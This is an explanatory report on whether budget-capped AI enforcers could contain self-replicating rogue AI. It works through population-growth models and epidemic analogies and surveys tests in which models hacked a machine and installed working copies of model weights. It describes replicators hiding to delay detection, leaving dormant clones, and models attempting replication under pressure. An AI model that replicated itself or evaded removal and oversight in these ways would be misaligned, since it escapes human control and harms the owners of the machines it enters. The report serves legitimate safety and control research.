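# Can AI enforcers on fixed budgets contain rogue AI that multiplies without limit?

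## What is the problem with policing rogue AI on a fixed budget?

Some proposals for controlling advanced AI would have trusted AI systems, acting on human authority, find and remove AI programs that run without anyone's permission. Humans would limit the computing power, money and access that the trusted systems may use, because those systems could themselves get out of control. A rogue system that copies itself from computer to computer has no such limits. It is an open question whether the trusted systems could still contain it, and apparently nobody has yet run an experiment that sets the two against each other.

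Suppose that one unauthorised copy starts on a rented server and that the number of copies doubles every week. At the end of each week the trusted systems remove up to 100 copies, the most their fixed budget covers. If they start work when there are 64 copies, the 64 become 128 over the week and 100 are removed. The remaining 28 grow to 56 over the next week, and all of those are removed. If they start one week later, at 128 copies, 156 are left after the first round, 212 after the second and nearly 1,900 after the sixth. The numbers are hypothetical, and no real population would double so regularly, but they show how, on a fixed budget, a delay of one week can let the copies multiply faster than the trusted systems can remove them.

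### Enforcers, replicators and caps

An enforcer is an AI system that humans have authorised to detect and remove rogue AI systems. A replicator is an AI system that runs without authorisation and starts more copies of itself. A replicator and all its descendants make up a lineage. A cap is a limit that humans set on the compute (computing power), money, copies or permissions an enforcer may use.

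*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on dangerous capabilities, defines self-replication as deploying a complete, working replica. To do this, a model must set up its weights (the numbers that training produced), the application code around them and the software environment in which both run, on other machines and without human supervision. Researchers now test models for this ability. Each replica needs a machine with room for all these parts, and somebody has to pay for that machine.

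*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) sets out a legal scheme in which an AI agent may create copies as long as each one is registered and has a responsible person behind it from its first act. An enforcer could multiply on the same terms. A rogue replicator is an AI that copies itself without this authorisation.

Under the same scheme, the organisation that deploys an agent writes a replication policy in advance. The policy limits how many copies the agent may create, how many levels deep the copying may go, which models and hosts the copies may use, what they may spend and access, and how long their credentials (the digital passes that let them act) stay valid. Software checks each replication against the policy before it goes ahead. Each new agent's credential derives from its creator's and cannot grant more authority, so revoking an agent's credential also revokes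 those of all its descendants. This is only a design on paper, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, similarly recommend that organisations deploying agents cap the agents' resources, population and cumulative spending, and set hard limits on how fast an agent may act and how often it may call its tools. They class such caps as a recovery measure, which contains a failure already under way. For prevention, they recommend deploying only models too weak to replicate, but acknowledge that finding the threshold is more a matter for the frontier laboratories. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) goes further and proposes legal ceilings on agency itself, modelled on emission standards, which assumes that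 someone can measure agency well enough to set a legal limit.

These proposals are for AI agents in general. Applying them to enforcers is a modest inference, since an enforcer is a deployed agent with unusual permissions.

How much a budget cap restricts an agent depends on how engineers build it. In *RSIGym* (2026), a software environment where AI agents carry out machine-learning research, each service checks the agent's remaining budget before doing any work and records how much was used afterwards. Once the budget runs out, the agent can do nothing more that draws on it, and any training run in progress stops. An enforcer on such a budget might stop partway through removing a rogue AI.

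*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes between a limit and a budget. An operating system limits a program's memory and processor time and terminates the program if it goes over, whatever the program is for. An agent plans around a budget, and as the budget runs low it can simplify its approach, accept lower quality or negotiate for more. An enforcer that plans this way could use its last removals where they do the most good. But if it can argue for a larger budget, the cap depends on whether the people who hear its requests are willing to refuse them.

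### Why cap an enforcer at all

An enforcer without a budget cap could become the uncontrolled power that people built it to prevent. It has to get into many computers, delete software that may resist deletion, and obtain more hardware when it runs short. A replicator needs much the same skills. The enforcer differs in having human authorisation, which means little unless humans can revoke it.

Controlling resources is one way to keep that possibility open. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of how the law might identify AI agents and assign liability for them, argues that compute is a "hard resource constraint". An agent needs compute to run at all, and with more of it can run larger swarms, reason for longer and use more memory. Whoever controls the supply therefore has leverage over what the agent does, even if the agent doesn't fear punishment or care whether it survives. An enforcer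 that is allowed to acquire its own compute can't be controlled this way, however well it behaved in tests.

A cap also limits the damage from error. If an enforcer wrongly classifies a hospital's scheduling agent as rogue, every removal does harm, and a limit of 100 removals a week limits that harm, though unfortunately it limits rightful removals too. Blycha and colleagues face a smaller version of this problem, where one learning system oversees other agents. They would let the overseer narrow an agent's authority or call in a human, but never widen authority on its own. Because a wrongful restriction can put the agent's owner in breach of contract, they also put bounds on the narrowing. Those bounds would matter most for an enforcer, since its only job is removal.

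Enforcers' values may also change as they copy and adapt. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) builds on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. The conditions don't require genes, and enforcers that copy and modify themselves would meet all three. If operators kept copying whichever version made the most removals, they would end up favouring versions that treat doubtful cases as rogue and skip the slower checks, even though nobody had chosen that.

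This worry is somewhat overstated, because bit-for-bit copies start with the same values as the original. Those values drift only if something changes them, such as retraining, edited instructions or accumulated memory, so a rule against self-modification would address drift more directly than a cap on numbers does. Long chains of copying may also cause drift. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, warns that models can take account of only so much text at once, and that their decisions may get worse further down the chain as this text becomes contaminated. The benchmark allows only one level of replication per task, so the warning is not a measured result.

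### Restraint binds only the side that obeys

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge the main objection, which is that their scheme doesn't stop an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, from spreading onto hardware outside the register. Banks, airlines and other registered parties can refuse to deal with such a copy, which cuts off some of its supplies, but the limit on numbers can't be enforced against it.

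Reid and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They say that in open environments, where agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, no party can enforce a shutdown once a self-sustaining population has escaped control. They place this failure at the limit of what an organisation can address through how it deploys its own agents. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the danger is greatest with agents that ignore resource quotas and instructions not to proliferate, which are the agents enforcers are meant to remove. Capping every agent's resources could therefore constrain the enforcers while the replicators use whatever they can rent or steal.

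The need for human approval can also unintentionally tighten the cap on enforcers. Blycha and colleagues observe that a group of agents that grows by copying can send requests for approval faster than the responsible person can review them. They propose a maximum rate of requests, above which software narrows what the group may do, or suspends further copying, until the person has caught up. That seems sensible for a company's purchasing agents. But enforcers pursuing a rogue AI that keeps doubling would lose powers as their caseload grew, even with plenty of compute left in the budget, because nobody can double a person's capacity to review requests in a week.

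### Selection for fewer constraints

Hendrycks has a more general reason to expect the restrained side to lose. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. He also argues that competition between companies and between states may weaken safety measures so much that selection becomes a dominant force in AI development. He therefore thinks the most influential AI systems are likely to be selfish.

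The step in the argument that matters most for enforcers comes from a story about the future, which its author labels fictional and speculative. In the story, some firms instruct their agents never to break the law, while less responsible firms instruct theirs not to get caught. Agents with the weaker instruction generally do better because they can break the law when it would benefit them and nobody would notice, even if they rarely do. Later, the systems with the fewest constraints improve fastest and drift furthest from what their programmers intended. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument, but it draws heavily on the earlier paper and should not count as independent support.

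Only part of this transfers to capped enforcers, because the constraints in the story are moral and legal, and the agents compete to be useful to the firms that run them. An enforcer has to remove copies faster than new ones appear, but it doesn't have to multiply faster than the replicator. Extra options also help a system only while using them carries no penalty, and enforcers try to impose one. Hendrycks treats the intensity of selection as unsettled and allows that coordination on an unprecedented scale could suppress the competition behind it. His evidence is mostly biological analogy and the history of AI design, which can support a claim about the direction of the pressure but doesn't give a rate.

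He also notes in his paper that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without breeding it out, because some aggressive people behave well whenever they would be caught. Enforcers that remove whatever they can find may similarly leave behind the copies that are hardest to find, and the next generation would descend from those. Each removal would then take more resources as the campaign went on. This too is an analogy, but it suggests that a cap that is high enough in the first month may be too low by the sixth.

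Even so, Hendrycks proposes that AI systems band together, with human help, to stop AI defectors from exploiting the rest. He calls such a group a "Leviathan", a name he borrows from Thomas Hobbes, and models it on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of how humans combined against would-be tyrants. He thinks it may be the best defence against individual selfish systems.

He hedges the idea heavily. The members might collude against humans, so the group must stay partly dependent on humans, and that dependence has to be imposed artificially in a way that evolutionary pressure may eventually overcome. The group also works only as long as no single agent is stronger than all the others combined. A resource cap, which he does not mention here, would be one way to impose dependence, but it would also make the condition about strength harder to maintain. A lineage whose copies act together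 is in effect a single agent that grows stronger every week, while a cap keeps the enforcers' combined strength fixed. Even if the enforcers easily outmatch the lineage at first, they may no longer do so some weeks later.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives enforcers a smaller role. It divides responses to an AI system that works against human control into three classes by severity, and puts "countermeasure AI deployment" in the mildest, along with closer monitoring and targeted isolation. Network and power shutdowns are in the more severe classes. At the other extreme is "hunter-killer" AI, an enforcer built to pursue its target across the world's networks, which might have to operate without any cap.

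### What decides the contest

Whether a capped enforcer wins depends on a few quantities, most of which were assumed in the example with 64 and 128 copies. One is the growth rate (r), which is how fast a replicator population grows, per copy per day, before enforcers remove any. A population that doubles every week has a growth rate of about 0.1. The rate depends on how quickly a copy can obtain another machine and start running on it. Many of the ways to persist require compute and so, as *SOCK* points out, money to buy it.

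The detection delay is the time between the first unauthorised copy and the start of removal. The enforcers won the version with a six-week delay and lost the version with a seven-week delay. Reid and colleagues think that early detection would require monitoring at the scale of the whole agent population, and that open environments have no platform between participants that anyone could use to do this.

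Removal capacity (h) is the number of replicator copies an enforcer can remove per day within its cap. It depends on the size of the cap and on how much compute, money and human approval each removal uses. Halving the resources needed per removal increases capacity as much as doubling the cap, without raising the same fears about power. Those resources can vary enormously. A cloud company might end a thousand copies by closing one account, while removing a single copy from a private machine abroad could take weeks of legal work. Gruetzemacher adds that a hostile system may leave dormant clones on scattered devices and start up again when the pressure relaxes, in which case enforcers would have to repeat the removal.

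The resource ceiling (K) is the largest replicator population that the obtainable computers and money can support. A single copy that doubled weekly would become about a million copies after 20 weeks and a billion after 30, but it would probably run short of suitable machines long before reaching a billion. If the ceiling is low enough, growth levels off while the population is still small enough for a fixed removal capacity to handle. Humans can lower the ceiling without giving the enforcers more resources. In the scheme of Blycha and colleagues, refusals by registered businesses would lower it slightly. Gruetzemacher would go much further if necessary, by denying a rogue system data centres, networks and power. He accepts that at the top of his scale the response would itself be a catastrophe for people who depend on the same power supply.

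These quantities also affect one another. A replicator that copies itself slowly to stay hidden has a lower growth rate but a longer detection delay, and it is not at all obvious which change matters more to an enforcer that can make only 100 removals a week.

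## When can a fixed removal capacity stop a growing population?

A fixed removal capacity can stop a growing population if the population is small enough that enforcers can remove copies faster than new ones appear. In the simplest case, this threshold depends only on the growth rate and the removal capacity. The equation for it is standard, but apparently nobody has published it as a model of enforcers. Its application to them is therefore an illustration with hypothetical numbers, as are its variants for populations with a ceiling, copies that are hard to find, and removal in bulk.

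### The escape threshold

Let N be the number of running copies and dN/dt the change in that number per day. Each copy adds r new copies a day, so the population gains rN. Enforcers working at their cap remove h copies a day, whether there are a thousand copies or a million. Together this gives

dN/dt = rN − h

Gains and removals are equal when N = h/r, which is the escape threshold. Below it, enforcers remove more copies than appear, and because fewer copies produce fewer new ones, the population shrinks faster each day. Above it, the copies that enforcers don't get to multiply as well, and the population grows faster each day. If removal starts when there are N₁ copies, the number t days later is

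N(t) = h/r + (N₁ − h/r)e^(rt)

so the distance from the threshold, in either direction, grows as fast as an unopposed population would.

Before removal starts, an initial N₀ copies grow to N₀e^(rt) after t days. Enforcers win only if they start while that number is still below h/r. Solving for t gives the longest detection delay they can afford:

t < (1/r) ln(h/(rN₀))

where ln is the natural logarithm.

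Suppose a lineage starts with 10 copies and doubles every 7 days, and enforcers can remove 100 copies a day. The growth rate is ln 2 divided by 7, or about 0.099 per day, so the escape threshold is about 1,010 copies. The lineage reaches it after a little under 47 days. Enforcers who start on day 40 face about 525 copies and clear them in just over a week. If they start on day 46, they face about 950 copies and need 29 days. On day 47 there are 1,050 copies, only 40 above the threshold, and the enforcers lose. After a week of removals at full capacity there are about 1,090 copies, and after ten weeks about 42,000. Enforcers with an imprecise count would struggle to tell in the first week whether they were narrowly winning or losing.

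| Case | Escape threshold | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 copies, 7-day doubling, 100 removals a day | about 1,010 copies | about 47 days |
| Twice the budget | about 2,020 copies | about 54 days |
| Ten times the budget | about 10,100 copies | about 70 days |
| Original budget, half the growth rate | about 2,020 copies | about 107 days |

Even if removals rise in proportion to spending, doubling the budget gives enforcers only 7 more days, because it doubles the threshold and the lineage reaches the new one after one more doubling. A tenfold budget gives them about 23 more days. Halving the growth rate helps much more, because it also doubles the threshold and makes every doubling take twice as long.

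This partly answers whether a replicator gains by copying itself slowly to stay hidden. In the example, a lineage that halves its growth rate gains only if its stealth delays the start of removal by more than 60 days. A lineage that could hide for a year would gain.

The equation treats the number of copies as a smooth quantity, which is a poor approximation when there are only ten. They might die out by chance, or they might double twice in the first week, and each extra early doubling brings the deadline forward by seven days. An operator should treat 47 days as a rough central estimate and plan for less.

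### A ceiling on growth

A common way to add the resource ceiling (K) to the equation is

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − h

The expression in brackets is close to 1 while the population is small and falls to 0 as the population reaches the resource ceiling, K. The number of new copies per day therefore rises until the population reaches half of K, where it peaks at rK/4, and then falls. Enforcers who can remove more than rK/4 copies a day can eliminate the population whatever its starting size.

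With a ceiling of 100,000 copies and the same 7-day doubling time, growth peaks at about 2,475 new copies a day. The ceiling is a made-up figure, and the real limit would have to be estimated from evidence. At 100 removals a day, the ceiling makes almost no difference to the outcome. It raises the escape threshold from about 1,010 copies to about 1,020, and a population above that levels off at about 99,000. At 2,000 removals a day, the threshold is about 28,000 copies, and a population above it levels off at about 72,000.

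Fisheries scientists call the largest harvest that a population can survive its maximum sustainable yield. As Huang, Gong and Ruan (2013) explain, a population goes extinct if people harvest more than that. Fishery managers try to stay below this limit, which an enforcer has to exceed.

Exceeding it slightly may not help much, however. With 2,500 removals a day, the enforcers in the example would take nearly 600 days to clear a full population of 100,000, because when the population was near 50,000 they would remove only about 25 more copies a day than appeared. With 5,000 removals a day, they would need about 31 days. The required capacity also rises with the ceiling, so a budget that is sufficient this year may be too small if the number of suitable computers grows a lot.

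### Copies that are hard to find

So far the enforcers have used their full capacity every day, even against ten copies. In practice they have to find each copy before they can remove it, and finding copies is harder when there are few. One way to represent this is to replace h with

hN/(s + N)

where s measures how difficult the search is. It is the population at which enforcers achieve half their maximum. When there are far more copies than s, they remove nearly h a day. When there are far fewer, removals fall roughly in proportion to the population. Epidemiologists use the same expression for medical treatment that approaches a limit as patients multiply, for example in *Backward bifurcation underlies rich dynamics in simple disease models* (2015).

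The population now shrinks only while s + N is below h/r, so the escape threshold falls from h/r to h/r − s. If s is 500 in the original example, the threshold drops from about 1,010 copies to about 510, and the deadline shortens from 47 days to about 40. Enforcers with a nominal capacity of 100 removals a day would remove only about two copies a day when facing the initial ten.

If s exceeds h/r, containment fails at every population size, because even a handful of copies multiply faster than enforcers find them. In the example, this happens once s is above about 1,010. A plan that relies entirely on early detection would then fail, because starting earlier doesn't help.

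Spending on search can therefore be worth more than spending on removal. But when s is 500, doubling removal capacity raises the threshold from about 510 to about 1,520 copies, while reducing s to zero raises it only to 1,010. When s is 1,100, there is no threshold unless search improves or capacity increases enough to offset s. The better investment depends on the starting point and the cost of each improvement.

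### When one action removes many copies

An enforcer with a fixed capacity does worst when it has to remove copies one by one. If every copy entered its computer through the same software flaw, one patch could remove the copies from every computer whose owner installs it. A signature, a pattern that security software uses to recognise a program, could have a similar effect. Making a patch or signature takes about the same effort however many copies it removes.

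If these measures remove a constant share m of the population per day, the equation becomes

dN/dt = (r − m)N

and the escape threshold disappears. When m is greater than r, the population shrinks from any size, and when m is smaller it grows from any size. For a lineage that doubles every week, enforcers need to remove just under 10% of the copies per day. That share is the same for a thousand copies and for a million, so a late start means more damage but doesn't make containment impossible.

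A single patch is unlikely to keep removing the same share every day, because the copies it leaves behind are the ones it doesn't work on. If it instead removes 90% of the copies once, a lineage of 5,000 falls to 500, below the original threshold of about 1,010. If the lineage doubles every week, it needs about 23 days to recover. Enforcers who could produce a new patch at least every 23 days, each 90% effective against the surviving lineage, would hold the population down without removing copies one by one. If each patch worked on only half the copies, they would need one every week.

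For an enforcer with a fixed removal capacity, the variety within a lineage may matter more than its size. Identical copies are vulnerable to the same measure. Copies that run different models, get into computers by different routes and store their files differently would force enforcers back towards removing them one by one.

### Populations that cooperate

All these equations assume that the growth rate per copy stays the same or falls as the population grows. But copies that work together might get better at obtaining computers as their numbers rise. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) examines this possibility with a model from ecology.

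The size of the rogue population is the number of "units" in it, where a unit is an active AI system that can help add more. Copying weights to a disk or renting a server adds a unit only if it results in another working system. A unit may be an exact copy, an open-weight model on a hacked machine, a model that runs through stolen credentials, or an existing AI system recruited into the population. A main agent and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one system.

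Crawley and Tanaka start with units that work alone. Each makes an attempt to add units, which takes an average time τ and succeeds with probability q. A successful attempt adds κ units on average. Over the same period, the population loses a fraction μ of its units, for instance because their credentials expire or defenders shut them down. The equation is

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows if a unit's success rate q is above μ/κ and shrinks if it is below. For example, if each success adds one unit (κ = 1) and the population loses a fifth of its units each period (μ = 0.2), a unit must succeed more than one time in five for the population to grow. The starting size doesn't affect whether the population grows or shrinks, because additions and losses both scale with it. Without cooperation, growth depends only on the individual agent's ability.

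When units cooperate, they make one joint attempt per period, whose probability of success p(N) depends on their number:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

A joint success adds κN units rather than κ. The idea is that once the group finds a way in, every member can use it at the same time.

To find p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat each attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Searching a little deeper solves a constant share of the cases that have so far failed, but each additional level multiplies the amount of work. They assume that the useful work a population can do is proportional to its size, as it would be if members searched different branches and pooled their discoveries. This leads to

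p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

where p_ref is the success rate that testers measured in a group of N_ref units, and β, the collaboration gain, measures how much larger numbers help. The population breaks even when p(N) equals μ/κ, which they call p_crit. The critical population size is therefore

N_crit = N_ref[(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

The population shrinks below this threshold and grows above it. The formula requires κ to be greater than μ, since otherwise the population would shrink even if every attempt succeeded.

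Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect. The name comes from Warder Allee, who reported with Edith Bowen in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish on its own.

In Crawley and Tanaka's main example, a laboratory tests groups of up to 16 units. The largest group succeeds in 10% of attempts but needs 20% to break even, so the population appears bound to die out. The collaboration gain is 0.035, so each doubling of the population lowers the failure rate by only about 2.4% of its previous value. That still brings the failure rate from 90% down to 80% after nearly five doublings, at about 463 units. A population larger than that would grow, even though no individual agent had become more capable.

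They conclude that tests on small groups can't show that large ones are safe. They recommend "ecological red teaming", which means measuring in controlled environments how success changes with population size, and "population pacing", which means expanding deployments gradually while keeping them below the estimated critical size. More capable agents lower that size, so laboratories would have to re-estimate it for each new model. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16.

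### How firm is the figure of 463?

The figure is an illustration from what Crawley and Tanaka call a toy theory, and it is extremely sensitive to the collaboration gain, β. They fitted β to OpenAI's published results for one, four and sixteen agents on a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known software flaws. The fitted values ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning each agent was allowed. Changing β in the example from 0.035 to 0.025 gives a critical size of about 1,780, while changing it to 0.069 gives about 88. On a web-search benchmark, the fitted values were higher, from 0.113 to 0.328.

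Each fit uses only three data points, and neither benchmark involves adding units to a population. Crawley and Tanaka therefore treat the fits only as a check that the data are consistent with the model. They also cite an experiment with up to 1,024 agents on software reproduction tasks, in which success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents. This result supports the general shape of the curve, but it also comes from a different task.

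The assumption that work grows in proportion to numbers may also be wrong, because agents could repeat each other's work or spend much of their time communicating. Crawley and Tanaka try several alternatives. If useful work grows more slowly than the population (as N to the power 0.72), the critical size in the example rises to about 1,714. If a bottleneck makes useful work level off, the critical size is about 550, but no population can grow if the gain from collaboration is below a minimum. If crowding eventually reduces total useful work, the population grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 units. This upper limit would help enforcers, but the units could avoid it by splitting into independent groups or leaving the surplus idle.

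### What a fixed budget does to the model

The assumption that matters most for capped enforcers is that the population loses the same fraction μ of its units in every period, whatever its size. This is reasonable for credentials that expire. But it requires enforcers' removals to grow in proportion to the population, which a fixed budget rules out. Enforcers that remove 20 copies from a population of 100 would have to remove 20,000 from a population of 100,000.

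It is simple to replace the assumption, although Crawley and Tanaka don't do so. Let μ₀ be the fraction that the population loses without any enforcers. Enforcers who remove h copies a day take out hτ copies per period, so the total fraction lost is

μ(N) = μ₀ + hτ/N

As the population grows, the second term shrinks towards zero. Because removals are capped, even units that work alone now have a size threshold, at hτ/(κq − μ₀). This equals the escape threshold h/r, since their growth rate before enforcement is r = (κq − μ₀)/τ.

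For cooperating units, the two effects reinforce each other. Suppose that in the 463-unit example each period lasts one day, a success adds one unit per existing unit, and enforcers cause all losses by removing a fifth of the population each day. If they can remove at most 50 units a day, they reach that cap at 250 units. Above that size they remove a falling share, and the critical size drops from about 463 to about 270. At 2,000 units, the population would double about every 3 days, compared with about every 17 days if enforcers could still remove a fifth of it daily. With a cap of 100 removals a day, the critical size would stay at 463, because enforcers would not reach the cap until 500 units.

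This matters for the tests that Crawley and Tanaka recommend. A laboratory that measured the loss rate in a small population, while its enforcers had spare capacity, would overestimate the loss rate in a large one, and therefore the critical size. Overestimating the critical size is more dangerous than underestimating it. Testers would need to find the population at which the enforcers run out of capacity, as well as how success rises with numbers.

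Crawley and Tanaka mention that the loss rate could vary with size, because larger populations may be easier to detect. That could help capped enforcers considerably if it shortened the detection delay or made individual copies easier to find. But once enforcers are removing as many copies per day as they can, further detections only lengthen the queue, unless they lead to a patch that removes many copies at once or bring in other parties with their own resources.

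Cooperation also gives enforcers two options that the simple equation doesn't contain. If a population needs 463 units to grow, they can reduce it below that size and let ordinary losses eliminate the rest, provided those losses continue without them. They could also interfere with communication. In the model, a population of 600 would grow, but two groups of 300 that could not share discoveries would each shrink. Nobody has tested this on real replicators, which would presumably try to restore contact. But blocking a shared channel might use far less of a capped budget than removing hundreds of copies.

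### Epidemics with limited treatment

Epidemiologists have studied a closely related problem, in which the number of patients can outgrow the health system's capacity. In older epidemic models, the number of people treated rises in proportion to the number infected. Researchers began to consider limits on capacity after the 2003 SARS outbreak, when rising case numbers in Beijing led the Chinese government to create a dedicated hospital, according to *Analysis of SIR epidemic models with nonlinear incidence rate and treatment* (Hu, Ma and Ruan, 2012).

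Wang and Ruan (2004), in *Bifurcations in an epidemic model with constant removal rate of the infectives*, analysed a model in which treatment removes a constant number of infected people per unit of time, as long as anyone is infected. This is the same removal term as h in dN/dt = rN − h. The model also divides people into susceptible, infected and recovered, and infections slow down as fewer people remain susceptible, much as replicators would slow down near the limit of their resources.

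The model has a counterpart to rK/4. Liu and Jin (2013), in *Turing instabilities and spatial pattern formation in epidemic model with constant removal*, restate the condition. Let R₀ be the basic reproduction number, which is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. If R₀ is above 1, the disease has two possible steady levels as long as

H < (√R₀ − 1)²

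where H is the treatment capacity multiplied by λ/(d(d + γ)), with λ the transmission rate, d the natural death rate and γ the natural recovery rate. When H exceeds the right-hand side, no steady level of infection remains. With one set of values that Liu and Jin use, R₀ is about 3.2 and the treatment capacity is 0.5 in the model's units. Two steady levels exist in that case, and solving the condition shows that a capacity above about 0.58 would eliminate both.

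Wang and Ruan found that such a large capacity may be unnecessary. Hu and colleagues explain that the remaining steady levels can be unstable, so the infection doesn't stay at them. For some parameter values, the outcome depends on how many people are infected and susceptible at the start. Likewise, in the simple replicator equation, a removal capacity that eliminates a population starting at 950 copies fails to stop one starting at 1,050.

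Wang then modified the treatment term so that the number of people treated rises in proportion to infections until the health system is full, and stays constant after that. This probably describes enforcers better too, since they can't remove 100 copies a day from a population of ten. Hu and colleagues use the same term and show that it can produce a backward bifurcation, in which a disease can persist even when R₀ is below 1, though it would die out in classical models.

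In the model Hu and colleagues use, an outbreak can persist even when R₀ is below 1, because R₀ includes the effect of treatment, and treatment stops keeping pace once the system is full. In one of their examples, R₀ is about 0.5 but would be about 2 without treatment. A small outbreak therefore dies out, but a larger one can persist indefinitely if the system reaches capacity before about 2% of the population is infected. With more capacity, the disease dies out however large the outbreak is at the start.

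If enforcers defeated several small lineages of replicators, that would show only that removal outpaces growth while the enforcers have spare capacity. Concluding that they could also defeat a large lineage would be the equivalent mistake.

This result appears in more than one kind of model. *Backward bifurcation of a disease-severity-structured epidemic model with treatment* (2021) finds it in a model where only severe cases need treatment, if treatment capacity is relatively small. *Backward bifurcation underlies rich dynamics in simple disease models* uses a smoother treatment term, αI/(ω + I), and attributes the result to a constant inflow of new people, the spread of infection, and treatment that levels off as infections rise. For replicators, newly connected computers could be the equivalent of new people. This evidence comes from mathematical analysis and some numerical simulation,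 so it supports the claim that capacity limits create thresholds but can't supply their values for AI systems.

Some epidemic models include difficulties that enforcers would probably share. Li, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Emerging infectious disease dynamics with compliance and isolation resource constraints*, argue that limited capacity and imperfect public compliance together undermine isolation, and that researchers have not properly quantified their combined effect. Computer owners who ignore removal requests would be the parallel to imperfect compliance. Hu and colleagues also describe a model by Eckalbar and Eckalbar in which the number of people treated rises and then falls as infections increase. Enforcers' removal capacity might follow the same curve if every removal needed human approval, and the escape threshold would then be lower than a calculation with a fixed h suggests.

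The comparison is too favourable to enforcers in one respect. In the model that Wang and Ruan analysed, people who recover stay immune, so every treatment permanently reduces the number of people the disease can infect. But another copy of the rogue AI can infect a cleaned computer unless someone also fixes the flaw that let the first one in.

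## How fast and how far could rogue AI systems multiply?

Nobody has yet observed a rogue AI population growing outside a laboratory, so estimates of its growth rate and resource limits must start from controlled tests. In these tests, making a new copy took from half an hour on a server with powerful chips to several days on cheap household devices. But the testers told the models to replicate and removed many obstacles, so the results are good evidence of what AI systems can do under favourable conditions but much weaker evidence of how fast rogue AI would spread.

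### Tests of the separate steps

In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of tests that splits replication into four abilities: obtaining compute and other resources, obtaining a model's weights, setting up a copy on another machine, and keeping access to that machine. AISI tested seven leading models. The best did consistently well at obtaining compute, for example by navigating a cloud provider's interface, but they had trouble setting up copies and keeping access to the machines.

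Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the stronger models, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Ten tries is generous, although a large lineage of copies would also get many tries.

RepliBench scores each task separately, and AISI does not claim that passing every task means a model could replicate from start to finish. Small failure rates compound, so a model that completes each of ten steps 90% of the time completes all ten only about 35% of the time.

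In AISI's later measurements, success on replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to Air and colleagues, who add that the institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. They also cite an experiment by other researchers in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. The ability to replicate is therefore growing quickly, but there is little evidence that current systems would use it unprompted.

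### Tests of the whole sequence

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had made complete copies of themselves when told to and given the tools to operate a computer. Over ten trials, one model produced a separate working copy in 50% of cases and the other in 90%, according to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*. Ten trials are too few to estimate these rates precisely, since five successes in ten would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

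*Have Frontier AI Systems Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line?*, a critical review of the paper, calls the task rather trivial. It took roughly 30 steps and consisted mostly of copying a running system to another file system, using skills language models already had, such as writing code. In 2025 Pan and colleagues, from the same university, reached 70% with a smaller model. But as Air and colleagues point out, that model too had direct access to the machine it copied itself to, so it didn't have to break in.

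Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade added the step of breaking into another machine. In each run, an agent starts on one machine with the address of a second, which runs a web application with one planted flaw. The agent must find the flaw, gain control of the second machine, transfer a model's weights and supporting software, and start the copy. A run succeeds if the copy answers requests.

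| Model (release date) | Runs that ended in a working copy | Weights it copied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | Qwen3.5-122B |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | Qwen3.5-122B |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | Qwen3.5-122B |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 (0%) | Qwen3.5-122B |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | Qwen3.5-122B |
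| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | 9 of 47 (19%) | its own |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 16 of 48 (33%) | its own |

The rise from 6% to 81% occurred between models that Anthropic released nine months apart. One outside expert, Casanova-Mazet, singled out this trajectory as "genuinely new" in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The models improved mainly at installing a large piece of software on an unfamiliar machine, rather than at hacking, and AI companies have strong commercial reasons to develop that skill. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but then usually failed to move the weights. Opus 4.5 moved the weights in 32 of 37 runs, but only six of its copies ever answered a request. Opus 4.6 got the last steps right as well.

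In the tests behind the 81% figure, Claude and GPT models installed copies of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They couldn't copy themselves because Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of those models on their own systems. A lineage started by Opus 4.6 would therefore consist of Qwen copies after the first step, and from then on it would grow at Qwen's success rate.

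That rate was 19% against the first target, then 9% and 6% when copies of Qwen went on to attack a second and a third kind of target. Some or all of this drop may come from the targets, since each had a different flaw, but it also fits the decline down a chain of copies that *SOCK* warned about.

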